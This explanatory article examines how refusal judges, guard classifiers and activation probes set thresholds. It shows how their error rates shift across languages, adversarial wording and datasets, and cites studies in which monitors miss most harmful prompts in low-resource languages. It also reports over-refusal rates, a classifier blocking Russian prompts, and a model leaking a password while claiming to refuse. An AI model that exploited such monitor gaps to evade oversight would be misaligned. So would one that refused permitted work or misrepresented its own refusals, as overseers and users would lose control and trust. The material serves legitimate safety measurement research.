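# Do refusal detector thresholds carry over to other languages, long inputs, code and real traffic?

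## What refusal detectors decide and how their errors are counted

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse requests where an answer could help someone cause harm. Many developers also run separate safety systems that can block a request or cut off an answer. A refusal detector is any automatic system whose output people take to mean either "this was refused" or "this should be refused". Most detectors score each case and flag it if the score reaches a fixed threshold. Developers choose the threshold using one collection of text, often short and often in English, then apply it to all the text the detector receives. The same threshold can produce quite different errors in another language, in a very long document or in computer code.

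### Three kinds of detector

A refusal judge classifies a model's responses as refusals or answers, but doesn't block them. For example, a public agency might test how often its new chatbot declines to give medical advice by sending it thousands of questions and using a judge to sort the replies, since nobody has time to read them all. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes this sort of testing at Singapore's government technology agency, which wrote 1,600 basic prompts for two chatbots and derived another 33,600 harder ones from them. The paper lists three ways to build the judge: the simplest is to search for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I am sorry", and the others are to train a small classifier on examples of refusals or to ask a general-purpose language model whether the reply is a refusal. The language model worked best in Singapore, where the two chatbots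 responded in noticeably different ways. Goh and colleagues advise checking any judge against human labels, because its mistakes affect the reported safety score.

A guard is a separate classifier that reads a request, or a request with its response, and blocks what it scores as harmful. For example, if someone asks an assistant how to make a nerve agent, the guard stops the exchange. Anyone can download Meta's guard, Llama Guard. Anthropic, which makes Claude, runs its own guards, called Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 version, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and scores the reply together with the question while the model is still writing.

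A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the activations of the model it monitors, which are the numbers the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word). For example, if a user pastes in some code and asks Gemini for a way into somebody else's server, a probe turns Gemini's activations as it processes the message into a score for cyberattack. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built for this purpose at Google DeepMind. The simplest multiplies each token's activations by learned weights and averages the results over the whole input. Probes are cheap to run because the model has to compute its activations anyway, and the paper estimates that they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model do the checking.

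Guards and probes both help decide what to block, and Anthropic's system uses both. A probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines a probe and a guard. A first-stage flag doesn't block anything by itself, so the system can tolerate a much higher error rate at that stage than at the second.

### Two meanings of "false positive"

For a refusal judge, a refusal is the positive case, so a false positive is an answer that the judge counts as a refusal. False positives make a model look safer than it is on a test of dangerous requests, and more prone to refuse than it is on a test of harmless ones. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) used a phrase list as its judge and found both false positives and false negatives. The list counted compliant answers from OLMoE-1B-7B as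 refusals because they began with "As an AI", and it missed refusals from a model that steers the user elsewhere without using a listed phrase.

For a guard or a probe, the positive case is a harmful request or exchange, and a false positive is a harmless one that the detector flags. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* uses the term this way with customers, applying it to legitimate requests that the company's filters block.

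Models make a similar mistake without any guard when they refuse harmless requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) sorts a model's behaviour into four groups: harmful requests refused, harmful requests answered, harmless requests refused and harmless requests answered. The share of harmless requests that the model refuses is its over-refusal rate. Measuring this rate requires a refusal judge, which adds errors of its own. The paper uses WildGuard, a model that can also serve as a guard. Suppose a model really refuses 2% of harmless requests, and the judge spots every refusal but also mistakes 1% of answers for refusals. The measured over-refusal rate is then 2% plus 1% of the remaining 98%, or almost 3%, which is about one and a half times the true rate.

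Users can rarely tell whether the model refused or a guard intervened. When a classifier interrupts a reply from Claude, the API returns the stop reason "refusal", according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* attributes a wave of complaints to a classifier, yet one of its examples is "Claude" refusing to process Russian prompts. In the broad sense, over-refusal means the refusal or blocking of harmless requests, either by the model itself or by a guard or probe around it. The two need different remedies, because an operator can change a guard's threshold in minutes, but that doesn't affect the model's own refusals.

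### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector gives each case a score, which is higher the more the case looks like a positive one, meaning one the detector should flag. A threshold turns these scores into decisions, and two rates measure the errors. The false-positive rate is the share of negative cases that the detector flags. The miss rate is the share of positive cases that it does not flag. Many papers report recall, which is 100% minus the miss rate. The two error rates together make up the detector's operating point. Lowering the threshold catches more positive cases but also flags more negative ones, so each threshold has its own operating point.

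A model's refusals, by contrast, have no adjustable threshold. Mishra and colleagues treated refusal as a detector and tested 15 open models on requests they had reworded to disguise which were harmful. The median model refused 4.5% of the harmless requests and 32% of the harmful ones. A guard or probe could catch more harmful requests than the model merely by flagging more requests of every kind, so the researchers set each detector's threshold to flag exactly as many harmless requests as the model had refused. At that setting, Llama Guard 3 caught about 40% of the harmful requests.

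AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a detector ranks cases, without reference to any threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1.0 means that every positive outscores every negative. A detector can rank cases perfectly and still make bad decisions. *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026), a commissioned test of a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse, reports an AUROC of 1.000 for gambling harm in English. The service nevertheless missed 14.4% of the harmful cases and flagged none of the harmless ones. Some threshold would have separated the harmful cases from the harmless ones without error, but the service's decision rule was stricter about what it flagged.

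A detector with a high AUROC can also miss many harmful cases in use. AUROC counts pairs over the whole range of scores, while a deployed detector uses a threshold that flags very few harmless cases. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) tested a probe on harmful requests in indirect wording. Its AUROC was 0.92, but at a 1% false-positive rate it caught only 45% of the requests. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports a similar gap for detectors of malicious prompts, where the models with the highest AUROC were not always the best at low false-positive rates.

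Some detectors return only a label, "safe" or "unsafe", "refusal" or "answer". They still have a threshold, but their user cannot see it. A phrase-list judge flags a reply at the first match, though its author could have demanded two. A guard built on a language model works by writing a word, and Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, spell out the arithmetic. If u and s are the model's raw scores for the words "unsafe" and "safe", the probability of "unsafe" is

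p = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s)).

A guard that prints the more likely of the two words uses a threshold of 0.5 on p. Wang and Li, who are promoting their own guard, let the operator choose the threshold and give 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as example settings.

They also argue that Qwen3Guard, a rival from Alibaba, allows no such adjustment because it writes its verdict as text. That seems too strong, because Karne read the probability that Qwen3Guard assigned to "unsafe" and set an ordinary threshold on it. The restriction applies to people who receive only the text, as many customers of a hosted service do.

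Even when a guard's probabilities are available, there may be little room to adjust its threshold, because guards that reason in writing before giving a verdict tend to produce scores close to zero or one. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of one such guard's scores were at zero or one, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% false-positive rate. Karne had similar trouble with gpt-oss-safeguard, a reasoning guard from OpenAI. Its 1% threshold was within a hundred-millionth of 1, rounding noise determined some verdicts, and between 17 and 25% of requests changed verdict from one run to the next.

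### How developers set a threshold

Developers usually set a threshold using only harmless prompts that were not used in training (validation data). They score the prompts and pick the value that only a chosen share of them reaches. Karne took 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of them, or 100 messages. Those thresholds stayed fixed for every later test. With a target of 0.1%, the threshold would depend on only ten messages from the same pool, which is a small sample.

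Other developers start from different targets. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their main guards to flag 0.1% of WildChat. For the low-compute first stage of one system, they chose a threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of known attacks, which sent about 10% of traffic on to the second stage. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of errors. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a miss, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless security question that resembles an attack. These weights reflect the developer's judgement of how much annoyance to ordinary users is acceptable for each attack caught.

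Whatever the target rate, a threshold depends on the validation data used to set it. Karne's validation pool left out messages over 512 tokens, so it provides no evidence about long documents. When Karne applied the same thresholds to harmless messages from a second public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, they flagged between 2.0 and 3.6%, two to almost four times the intended rate. The second pool had a larger share of English, 79% compared with 46% in the first, but this did not keep the rate down to the target. Both pools held ordinary chatbot messages that had passed the same filters.

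### When harm is rare

Whether a false-positive rate of 1% is small depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are truly harmful. If 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful, a guard that catches 90% of them will correctly flag 90 exchanges and, at that false-positive rate, wrongly flag 9,999.

| | At a 0.1% false-positive rate | At a 1% false-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful exchanges caught | 90 | 90 |
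| Harmful exchanges missed | 10 | 10 |
| Harmless exchanges flagged | about 1,000 | about 10,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| Share of all traffic flagged | 0.11% | 1.01% |

At the lower false positive rate, 0.1%, about one flag in twelve is correct, and at the higher rate fewer than one in a hundred are. The share of correct flags depends almost entirely on the number of false positives. Even if the guard caught all 100 harmful exchanges at the 0.1% rate, that share would rise only from 8.3% to 9.1%.

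That share of correct flags is the guard's precision. Test sets often overstate it because about half their cases are harmful. A social-engineering detector in Tuzhykov's study had a precision of 95.7% on a balanced English set, with a recall of 92.5% and a false-positive rate of 4.3%. If one message in a hundred were harmful, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 18%. For this reason, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, avoid measures that depend on the base rate. They report how much a detector catches when its false-positive rate is capped at 10%, which would mean about 100,000 false flags in the example above.

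The last row of the table is the flag rate, the share of all traffic that a detector flags, rightly or wrongly. Operators can get it from their logs without labelling anything, so they tend to publish it, sometimes as the "refusal rate". When harm is very rare, the flag rate is close to the false-positive rate. A jump in the flag rate can mean more attacks or more false positives, and someone has to read the flagged exchanges to tell them apart.

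An average over all traffic can also hide a high error rate in one slice. A slice is a part of the traffic that someone measures separately, such as one language, one range of lengths, or code. Suppose 5% of the million exchanges are in a language where the guard's false-positive rate is 1%, and the rate is 0.1% everywhere else. The overall rate is only 0.145%, but speakers of that language receive about 500 of the 1,450 false flags.

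Precision changes with the base rate of harmful cases, even if the detector works the same way. The false-positive rate, miss rate and AUROC don't depend on that base rate, but they do depend on what the harmless and harmful cases look like. Which of these measures stay the same at a fixed threshold when the language, length, content or source of the traffic changes?

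## Why a threshold can fail where the ranking of scores survives

Each of these measures can change, and they don't all change together. Suppose a detector scores every French request slightly higher than the same request in English. Harmful French requests still outscore harmless ones as often as in English, so the AUROC is the same in both languages. But more of the harmless French requests reach the threshold, so the false-positive rate rises. An example with invented scores shows how large this effect can be, along with two other shifts that change the error rates, one of which no threshold can fix.

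### Five languages and one threshold

Suppose a guard's scores for harmless English prompts are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for harmful English prompts have the same distribution but a mean of 3. To flag 1% of harmless prompts, the developer sets the threshold at 2.33. The miss rate, which is the share of harmful prompts that score below the threshold, is then 25%. The AUROC is 0.98.

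Three formulas give these numbers for any pair of bell curves. Let t be the threshold, m₀ and s₀ the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores, and m₁ and s₁ those of the harmful scores. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

false-positive rate = 1 − Φ((t − m₀) / s₀)

miss rate = Φ((t − m₁) / s₁)

AUROC = Φ((m₁ − m₀) / √(s₀² + s₁²))

The AUROC depends only on the gap between the means and on the two spreads. Adding the same amount to every score raises both means equally, so the gap stays the same.

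The table shows results for four other languages at the English threshold of 2.33. The last column gives the miss rate after the developer moves the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts in each language.

| Scores compared with English | False-positive rate at 2.33 | Miss rate at 2.33 | AUROC | Miss rate after resetting to 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English itself | 1% | 25% | 0.98 | 25% |
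| All scores 0.7 higher | 5.2% | 8.5% | 0.98 | 25% |
| All scores 0.7 lower | 0.12% | 51% | 0.98 | 25% |
| Harmless scores spread to a standard deviation of 1.3 | 3.7% | 25% | 0.97 | 51% |
| Harmful scores average only 1.5 | 1% | 80% | 0.86 | 80% |

If all scores in a language are 0.7 higher than in English, the guard flags harmless prompts at five times the intended rate, though it also catches more harmful ones. If all scores are 0.7 lower, the guard misses half of the harmful prompts, but few people will complain, because it flags only about one harmless prompt in 800. In both cases the guard ranks prompts exactly as well as it does in English, and raising the threshold by 0.7 to 3.03 in the first case, or lowering it by 0.7 to 1.63 in the second, restores both English error rates.

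A wider spread of harmless scores is harder to correct. Extreme scores are more common, so 3.7% of harmless prompts now reach the threshold. Raising the threshold to 3.02 brings that rate back to 1% but doubles the miss rate to 51%. The AUROC has fallen by less than 0.02, so someone who looked only at the ranking would hardly notice a problem.

In the last language, harmful prompts score only 1.5 on average, perhaps because the underlying model understands the language poorly. Harmless prompts score the same as in English, so the threshold still flags the share of them that the developer intended, but the guard misses 80% of harmful prompts. Lowering the threshold to 0.83 would bring the miss rate back to 25% but would flag 20% of harmless prompts. No threshold can match both English error rates, because the two groups of scores overlap too much. The developer has to retrain the guard for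 that language or replace it.

A detector can therefore have the same false-positive rate in two languages and barely work in one of them. Out of a million requests, 100 of them harmful, the guard flags about 10,070 in English and about 10,020 in the language with the overlapping scores, a difference that no operator would notice in the logs. In the extreme case, a detector that gives harmful and harmless prompts the same distribution of scores flags 1% of each, and its false-positive rate is still on target. A developer can find this failure only by testing with harmful prompts in that language. These are harder to get than harmless prompts, which a developer can collect from ordinary traffic.

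A shift also multiplies the false-positive rate by more when the target is strict. Raising all scores by 0.7 multiplies a rate of 10% by 2.8, a rate of 1% by about 5 and a rate of 0.1% by more than 8, because a stricter threshold sits further into the thin tail of the harmless scores, where the curve is steepest in relative terms. At the usual targets of 0.1 to 1%, modest differences between languages can therefore matter a lot.

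Real scores don't follow a bell curve exactly, but the approximation can be good. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) used only the mean and spread of harmless scores to account for changes in the false-positive rate after model updates. Their estimates were within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 cases.

### Telling a shift from a weaker signal

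*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) compares the two kinds of failure on artificial data, so that the cause of each error is known. The paper is about quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that the model needs fewer resources to run. This can disturb the activations that a probe depends on. The same arithmetic applies whatever causes the disturbance, including a change of language.

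Varshney's artificial probe began with an AUROC of 0.804 and an accuracy of 73.5% at its threshold. A large uniform shift in the scores left the AUROC unchanged but cut the accuracy to 55%, not far above guessing. Refitting the threshold raised the accuracy to 71.9%, recovering 91% of the loss. Refitting on undisturbed scores also gave 71.9%, so the remaining gap comes from the refitting, not the shift.

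Varshney then weakened the signal by scaling down the activations along the probe's direction to 60% and then 30% of their original strength. The AUROC fell to 0.759 and 0.670, and the accuracy to 67.5% and 57.9%. This time a new threshold recovered only 17% and 37% of the lost accuracy, respectively. In the milder case a retrained probe recovered all of it, so the activations still contained the information, but the old probe's weights no longer suited them.

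A falling AUROC shows that the ranking has got worse, but not whether the scores have also shifted. To check for a shift, Varshney fits a line through the new scores plotted against the old ones for the same cases. A pure shift gives a slope of 1, while the weakened signals gave slopes of 0.69 and 0.45. A developer could do the same with requests and their translations, provided the translations keep the meaning. Varshney acknowledges that artificial data can't be used to estimate how often each failure occurs in practice.

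In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) froze thresholds on a harmfulness score computed inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their probe inserts three artificial tokens before the user's message and measures how much attention weight the model gives them. A classifier built from decision trees turns these measurements into a score between 0 and 1. After training on 2,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful and harmless requests, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.985 on other prompts from the same collection.

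Luo and colleagues' clearest example of a misplaced threshold involves no change of language. They set a threshold to flag 1% of harmless BeaverTails prompts, then applied it to prompts from JailbreakBench, a separate test set. The threshold was higher than every JailbreakBench score, so the probe flagged nothing. Yet the same probe ranked the plainly worded JailbreakBench prompts well, with an AUROC of 0.936. They attribute the failure to a difference in the scale of the scores between the two datasets. When they set the threshold on harmless JailbreakBench prompts instead, the probe began to flag prompts again.

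WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts in adversarial wording, gave a less extreme result. A threshold set for 1% false positives flagged only 0.2% of its harmless prompts and caught 3% of its harmful ones. A correctly placed threshold would have caught 25%, a large improvement that still leaves most harmful prompts undetected. This resembles the invented language whose scores were all too low, except that the ranking had also got worse (AUROC 0.850).

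Luo and colleagues compared languages at a threshold of 0.5 using F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 when a detector makes no errors. They then chose a new threshold for each set of prompts, using a labeled sample.

| Prompts | AUROC | F1 with the frozen threshold | F1 with a new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, held out | 0.985 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
| English, translated and back again | 0.987 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
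| English, paraphrased | 0.858 | 0.734 | 0.769 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 0.559 | 0.664 |
| Chinese | 0.802 | 0.731 | 0.719 |
| French | 0.778 | 0.688 | 0.749 |

In Chinese and French, most of the damage looks like lost separation between the two groups of scores rather than a shift in them, so Luo and colleagues' conclusion that thresholds fail before rankings do overstates how well the rankings hold up in these languages. If the scores were bell-shaped with equal spreads, an AUROC of 0.985 would put the two means about 3.1 standard deviations apart. The Chinese and French AUROCs would put them only 1.2 and 1.1 apart, which is less than the 1.5 in the invented language that no threshold could repair. The new threshold recovered about a quarter of the lost F1 in French and made the Chinese result slightly worse.

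F1 also exaggerates some threshold failures, because it depends on the share of harmful prompts in each set. When the researchers gave harmful and harmless prompts equal weight and carried over the best threshold from BeaverTails, F1 on WildJailbreak was 0.790, close to the best possible 0.796. So a threshold in the middle of the range transferred well to the same prompts on which the strict 1% threshold failed. This is expected from the bell curves, because a small change in the scores matters most in the tail.

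Translating a test set can distort the results. The researchers' detector had an AUROC of 0.228 on Japanese prompts, meaning that harmless prompts usually scored higher than harmful ones. They traced this to their translation software, which had made the Japanese prompts far more alike in wording than the English originals, and they don't treat it as evidence about Japanese. The choice of classifier also matters. Two simpler classifiers did as well as the decision trees on BeaverTails, but their average AUROC across the changed sets was 0.55 and 0.64, compared with 0.75 for the trees. A poor ranking in a new language may therefore come from the detector rather than the underlying model.

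### The refusal direction in different languages

Other researchers have looked directly at how models represent harmful requests in each language. Many of them use the refusal direction, which is the model's mean activation on harmful prompts minus its mean activation on harmless ones, taken at one layer and one token position:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

A developer can use this direction as a simple probe by scoring how far each prompt's activations lie along r. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the direction in 14 languages, using prompts machine-translated from English. They found that the direction computed from English prompts affects refusal in many other languages, and that the directions from different languages are roughly parallel.

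A single threshold may not work in all of these languages, even if their directions agree. Suppose that using French adds the same vector, c, to the activations for every prompt, harmful or harmless. The French direction is then identical to the English one, because c cancels when we take the difference between the harmful and harmless means. But c still shifts every French score by the same amount, its component along r. If that component is large, the English threshold is in the wrong place for French.

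The directions can also agree but differ in length. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a multilingual model in which languages share a way of representing harm. The distance between harmful and harmless prompts was 37.4 in English but only 22 to 25 in the Indian languages tested. If the harmless scores and the spreads were the same in every language, the gap of 3 in the bell-curve example would shrink to between 1.8 and 2.0 for those languages, and the English threshold would miss 63 to 71% of their harmful prompts.

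If the directions do not agree, a probe built on the English one loses its signal. In another language, the gap between the mean scores of harmful and harmless prompts is the length of that language's own direction multiplied by the cosine of its angle to the English direction, so the gap is close to zero when the two are nearly at right angles. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found a cosine of about −0.01 for Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct at the layer that worked best for English. Tajik and Yoruba also diverged from English at that layer, while Belarusian stayed close to it. The Bashkir and Tajik directions were closer to the English one at other layers, so a probe fixed at a single layer might fail on these languages even if the model does represent harm in them.

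Both studies also measured separation with the silhouette score. For each prompt, let a be its average distance from the other prompts in its own group (harmful or harmless) and b its average distance from the prompts in the other group. The prompt's silhouette is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score is the average over all prompts. It would be close to 1 for two tight groups that lie far apart and close to 0 for two groups that overlap. Ivanova reports the following values, along with the share of harmful requests that the model answered, which an automatic judge, WildGuard, estimated.

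| Language | Silhouette score | 95% interval | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.356 | 0.345 to 0.377 | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 0.155 to 0.195 | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | 0.085 | not given | 61.5% |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 0.061 to 0.082 | 92.0% |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 0.045 to 0.061 | 87.9% |

In this model, languages with weaker separation also show weaker refusal, apart from the order of the last two, whose intervals touch. The pattern is less consistent in the earlier study by Wang and colleagues, which gives silhouette scores for five of its languages in three models. English always scored highest, but Yoruba scored above German in two of the models. In one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, Yoruba scored 0.317 and German 0.218, although the model answered 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. Yoruba also scored 0.288 in Qwen2.5-7B, more than three times what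 Ivanova found in a larger model of the same family.

The silhouette score is a poor guide to how well a detector can rank prompts, because it counts distance in every dimension of the activations, while a probe can ignore dimensions unrelated to harm. If two groups of points in 1,000 dimensions had a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension and means 3 apart, a probe along the line between the means would have an AUROC of 0.98, as in the English example, but the silhouette score would be about 0.002. The score of 0.046 for Bashkir is therefore compatible with either a good detector or a useless one.

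Neither study set a threshold on the scores, so neither counted false positives or misses. A researcher could do this by setting a threshold on English prompts, then counting false positives on harmless prompts and misses on harmful ones in each of the other languages. That would show whether the scores had shifted, spread out or come to overlap.

The test prompts may also distort the measured separation. Both studies used machine translation, and Ivanova, who checked the new translations by drawing on Russian, Turkish and Farsi, had least confidence in the Bashkir ones. A harmful request that loses its meaning in translation will look more like a harmless one. Both studies also took their harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions that differ from the harmful prompts in more than harmfulness. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) points out that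 they differ systematically in length, which makes the two groups easier to separate. It instead uses XSTest, whose harmless requests resemble harmful ones, translated into nine languages. With these harder cases, separation got worse in languages with less training data.

Researchers disagree about whether models lose the distinction between harmful and harmless requests in low-resource languages. *Minionese* (2026) reports that in all three models tested, separation declines as training data becomes scarcer, but that a linear classifier can still detect harmfulness in all but the languages with the least data. In most failures, the model did represent the harm, but too weakly to trigger a refusal. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) attributes the failures to how models act on what they represent. Its test of whether a model represents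 harm uses a separate direction for each language.

These positions are easier to reconcile if the question is about a particular detector. A probe trained on Yoruba might work well on the same activations where a probe trained on English fails. In that case the model's activations still contain the distinction, but moving the English probe's threshold would not help, because it ranks Yoruba prompts in the wrong order. The developer would have to train the probe on Yoruba examples.

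## Refusal judges checked against human labels, language by language

A study's reported refusal rate for a language depends on the judge as well as the model. For example, Ivanova used WildGuard to estimate that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct answered 87.9% of harmful requests in Bashkir. If WildGuard missed refusals in Bashkir, the model was safer than this estimate suggests. Researchers can check a judge by having people who read the language label the same replies. Three studies from 2026 did this, covering sixteen languages in total. The judges erred badly on Japanese and Telugu prompts, in opposite directions.

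### How judges recognise a refusal

A judge that relies on a list of English phrases counts a Swahili refusal beginning "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as an answer. Translating the list helps only partly, because Swahili marks the subject, tense and negation within the verb. "I can't" is "siwezi" but "I won't be able to" is "sitaweza", so the list needs a separate entry for each form.

An English phrase list can still detect some refusals to prompts in other languages, because models often reply in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government AI safety institutes tested two open models in ten languages. One of the models replied in English to more than 75% of the Telugu prompts. An English phrase list could detect refusals only among those replies, so the measured refusal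 rate would partly reflect how often the model replied in English.

WildGuard, a trained classifier, reads a request together with the reply and decides, among other things, whether the reply is a refusal. The judge from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests, is Mistral-7B, a small language model, trained further on replies that people had labelled. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) used this judge in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* to sort the replies of 32 models to 631 requests to design toxins. They estimated by simulation that the judge's mistakes could move their final measure of risk by at most 1.5 percentage points. That measure is partly protected from these mistakes because it counts only replies with a plausible protein sequence, which a refusal would not normally contain. The refusal rates they report for each model have no such second check.

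A classifier can recognise refusal wordings that are not on a phrase list, but it may do badly on languages or styles missing from its training data. Refusals vary a lot even in English. Joad and colleagues found that steering a model along different refusal directions produced similar refusal rates but different kinds of refusal, including policy statements, requests for missing details and soft deflections.

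A general-purpose language model used as a judge needs a written definition of refusal, which helps determine which replies count as refusals, as a threshold does. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) told their judge to count any reply that gives no substantive help or offers a safe alternative. Vij and colleagues' definition required an outright refusal, with no compliance at any point. A reply that points out that an activity is illegal and suggests a lawful one, without declining, is a refusal under the first definition, but the annotators of Mandarin replies in the joint exercise marked such cases as "no". Two studies can therefore report different refusal rates for the same replies, even if both judges apply their definitions correctly.

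### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of a judge's accuracy is the share of replies on which it agrees with people. This share can be high for a useless judge. If people mark 10% of replies as refusals, a judge that never reports a refusal agrees with them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of replies on which the two agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned labels independently at its own overall refusal rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

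In the joint exercise, annotators read one model's replies to 400 Japanese prompts and marked 152 as refusals. The judge flagged 67 of these and no others, so it agreed with the annotators on 315 of the 400 replies, or 79%. Kappa is only 0.49, though, because the judge called 17% of the replies refusals and the annotators 38%, which makes the agreement expected by chance, c, 0.17 × 0.38 + 0.83 × 0.62, or about 0.58. For the other model, the judge found 150 of 224 refusals, again with no false positives, and kappa is 0.64.

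Vij and colleagues also report that 62% of the outputs in this test were in English, even though the prompts were in Japanese. Some of the missed refusals may therefore have been in English, and the recall of 44% for the first model covers all replies to the Japanese prompts, not only those written in Japanese.

### Polite, late and indirect refusals

Across the ten languages, the judge's labels differed from the human ones most often in Japanese (18.9%), followed by Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). They differed in at most 5% of cases in English, Cantonese, Malay and Swahili. A shortage of training data can't explain this order by itself, since developers have far more text in Japanese and French than in Swahili.

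These rates may mix two kinds of label, because the annotators recorded both whether a reply was a refusal and whether it was acceptable. The French team reported the two separately, and the judge disagreed with its annotators on about 3% of acceptability labels but 8% of refusal labels. A judge that is good at spotting harmful replies can therefore be worse at spotting refusals.

The judge missed some refusals because they came late in the reply or were phrased politely. English refusals in the test tended to open with "I cannot", while Farsi ones often explained the problem before declining, or offered a lawful alternative and never declined. The judge missed even explicit Farsi refusals unless they came at the start of the reply. The Farsi annotator suggests that the models had picked up a cultural norm, since a blunt refusal can seem rude. The Cantonese annotator found similar replies,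 including some that told the user "you should not do that" without saying that the model would not help. The judge made a plainer error in Swahili, where it labelled a reply beginning "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as no refusal.

The judge could also accept a stated refusal even when the reply gave away the information. In one French test, a model told to keep the password "Delta012" secret replied that it couldn't reveal the password, but could remind the user that it was not "Delta012". The judge recorded that the password was safe. In the most common type of disagreement overall, a model similarly gave a warning and then harmful details, and the judge rated the reply acceptable.

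Human labels are also imperfect. The four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds on a second reading. The Japanese annotators and the reviewers in Garg and colleagues' study could see the judge's verdicts while they worked, which probably made both groups more likely to agree with it.

### Hindi to Telugu

Garg and colleagues studied whether models refuse more when told they are being tested. Their judge, Gemma-4-31B-IT, labelled 47,880 replies in English and five Indian languages. One native speaker per Indian language then reviewed 320 of the judge's labels. Agreement (kappa) was 0.91 in Hindi, 0.88 in Kannada, 0.87 in Bengali and 0.85 in Tamil, but only 0.56 in Telugu. Nobody did this check in English.

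In all 68 Telugu disagreements, the judge had called the reply a refusal and the reviewer marked it as compliance. The published agreement and kappa imply that the judge found about 149 refusals in the sample, that the reviewer accepted about 81 of them, and that the judge's false-positive rate was about 28%. A second solution also fits the figures, but it would require the judge to have found refusals in about half of the replies to harmless requests, far more than it did in the full Telugu data.

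That estimate depends on very few prompts. Each sample of 320 contained 20 replies to each of only 16 prompts, eight harmful and eight harmless. Replies to four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements. On the other 12 prompts, the reviewer agreed with the judge on 91% of replies, close to the 93 to 96% in the other languages. With different prompts, agreement might have been close to normal in Telugu or low in Tamil.

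Comparing Gemma with a second judge did not reveal the problem. GPT-6 Luna, labelling a separate sample, agreed with Gemma in Telugu at a kappa of 0.88, the same as their average agreement over all languages. Either the two models made the same mistake, or the Telugu reviewer had a stricter idea of refusal than the other reviewers. One reviewer per language is too few to tell which, but the result does show that agreement between two judges is weak evidence that either agrees with people.

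The following table sets the Telugu results beside the Japanese ones.

| Replies checked | Refusals according to people | Refusals according to the judge | Recall | False-positive rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese prompts, first model | 38% | 17% | 44% | 0% | 0.49 |
| Japanese prompts, second model | 56% | 38% | 67% | 0% | 0.64 |
| Telugu prompts, four models | about 25% | about 47% | 100% | about 28% | 0.56 |

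The three kappas are similar, but the first judge reports less than half of the refusals people found, and the Telugu judge reports almost twice as many as people did. Interpreting a refusal rate requires the recall and the false-positive rate separately.

Each row gives a single operating point, so none shows how well the judge ranks replies. A judge with no false positives and many misses might be too strict, and a lower threshold would then help. Because these judges return only labels, making one less strict would require a researcher to read the label probabilities or rewrite the definition of refusal, then check the results against human labels again.

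### African languages, and judges that refuse to judge

In *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) trained a refusal classifier on ten African languages and English. It scored an F1 above 90 out of 100 on both the African and the English test data, while an existing multilingual classifier scored below 70. When the two were used to measure how often real models refused harmful prompts, the older classifier gave low refusal rates for most African languages, and the new one gave higher rates. Azime and colleagues attribute this partly to the older classifier reading only the first 512 tokens. It also had no specific training on African languages.

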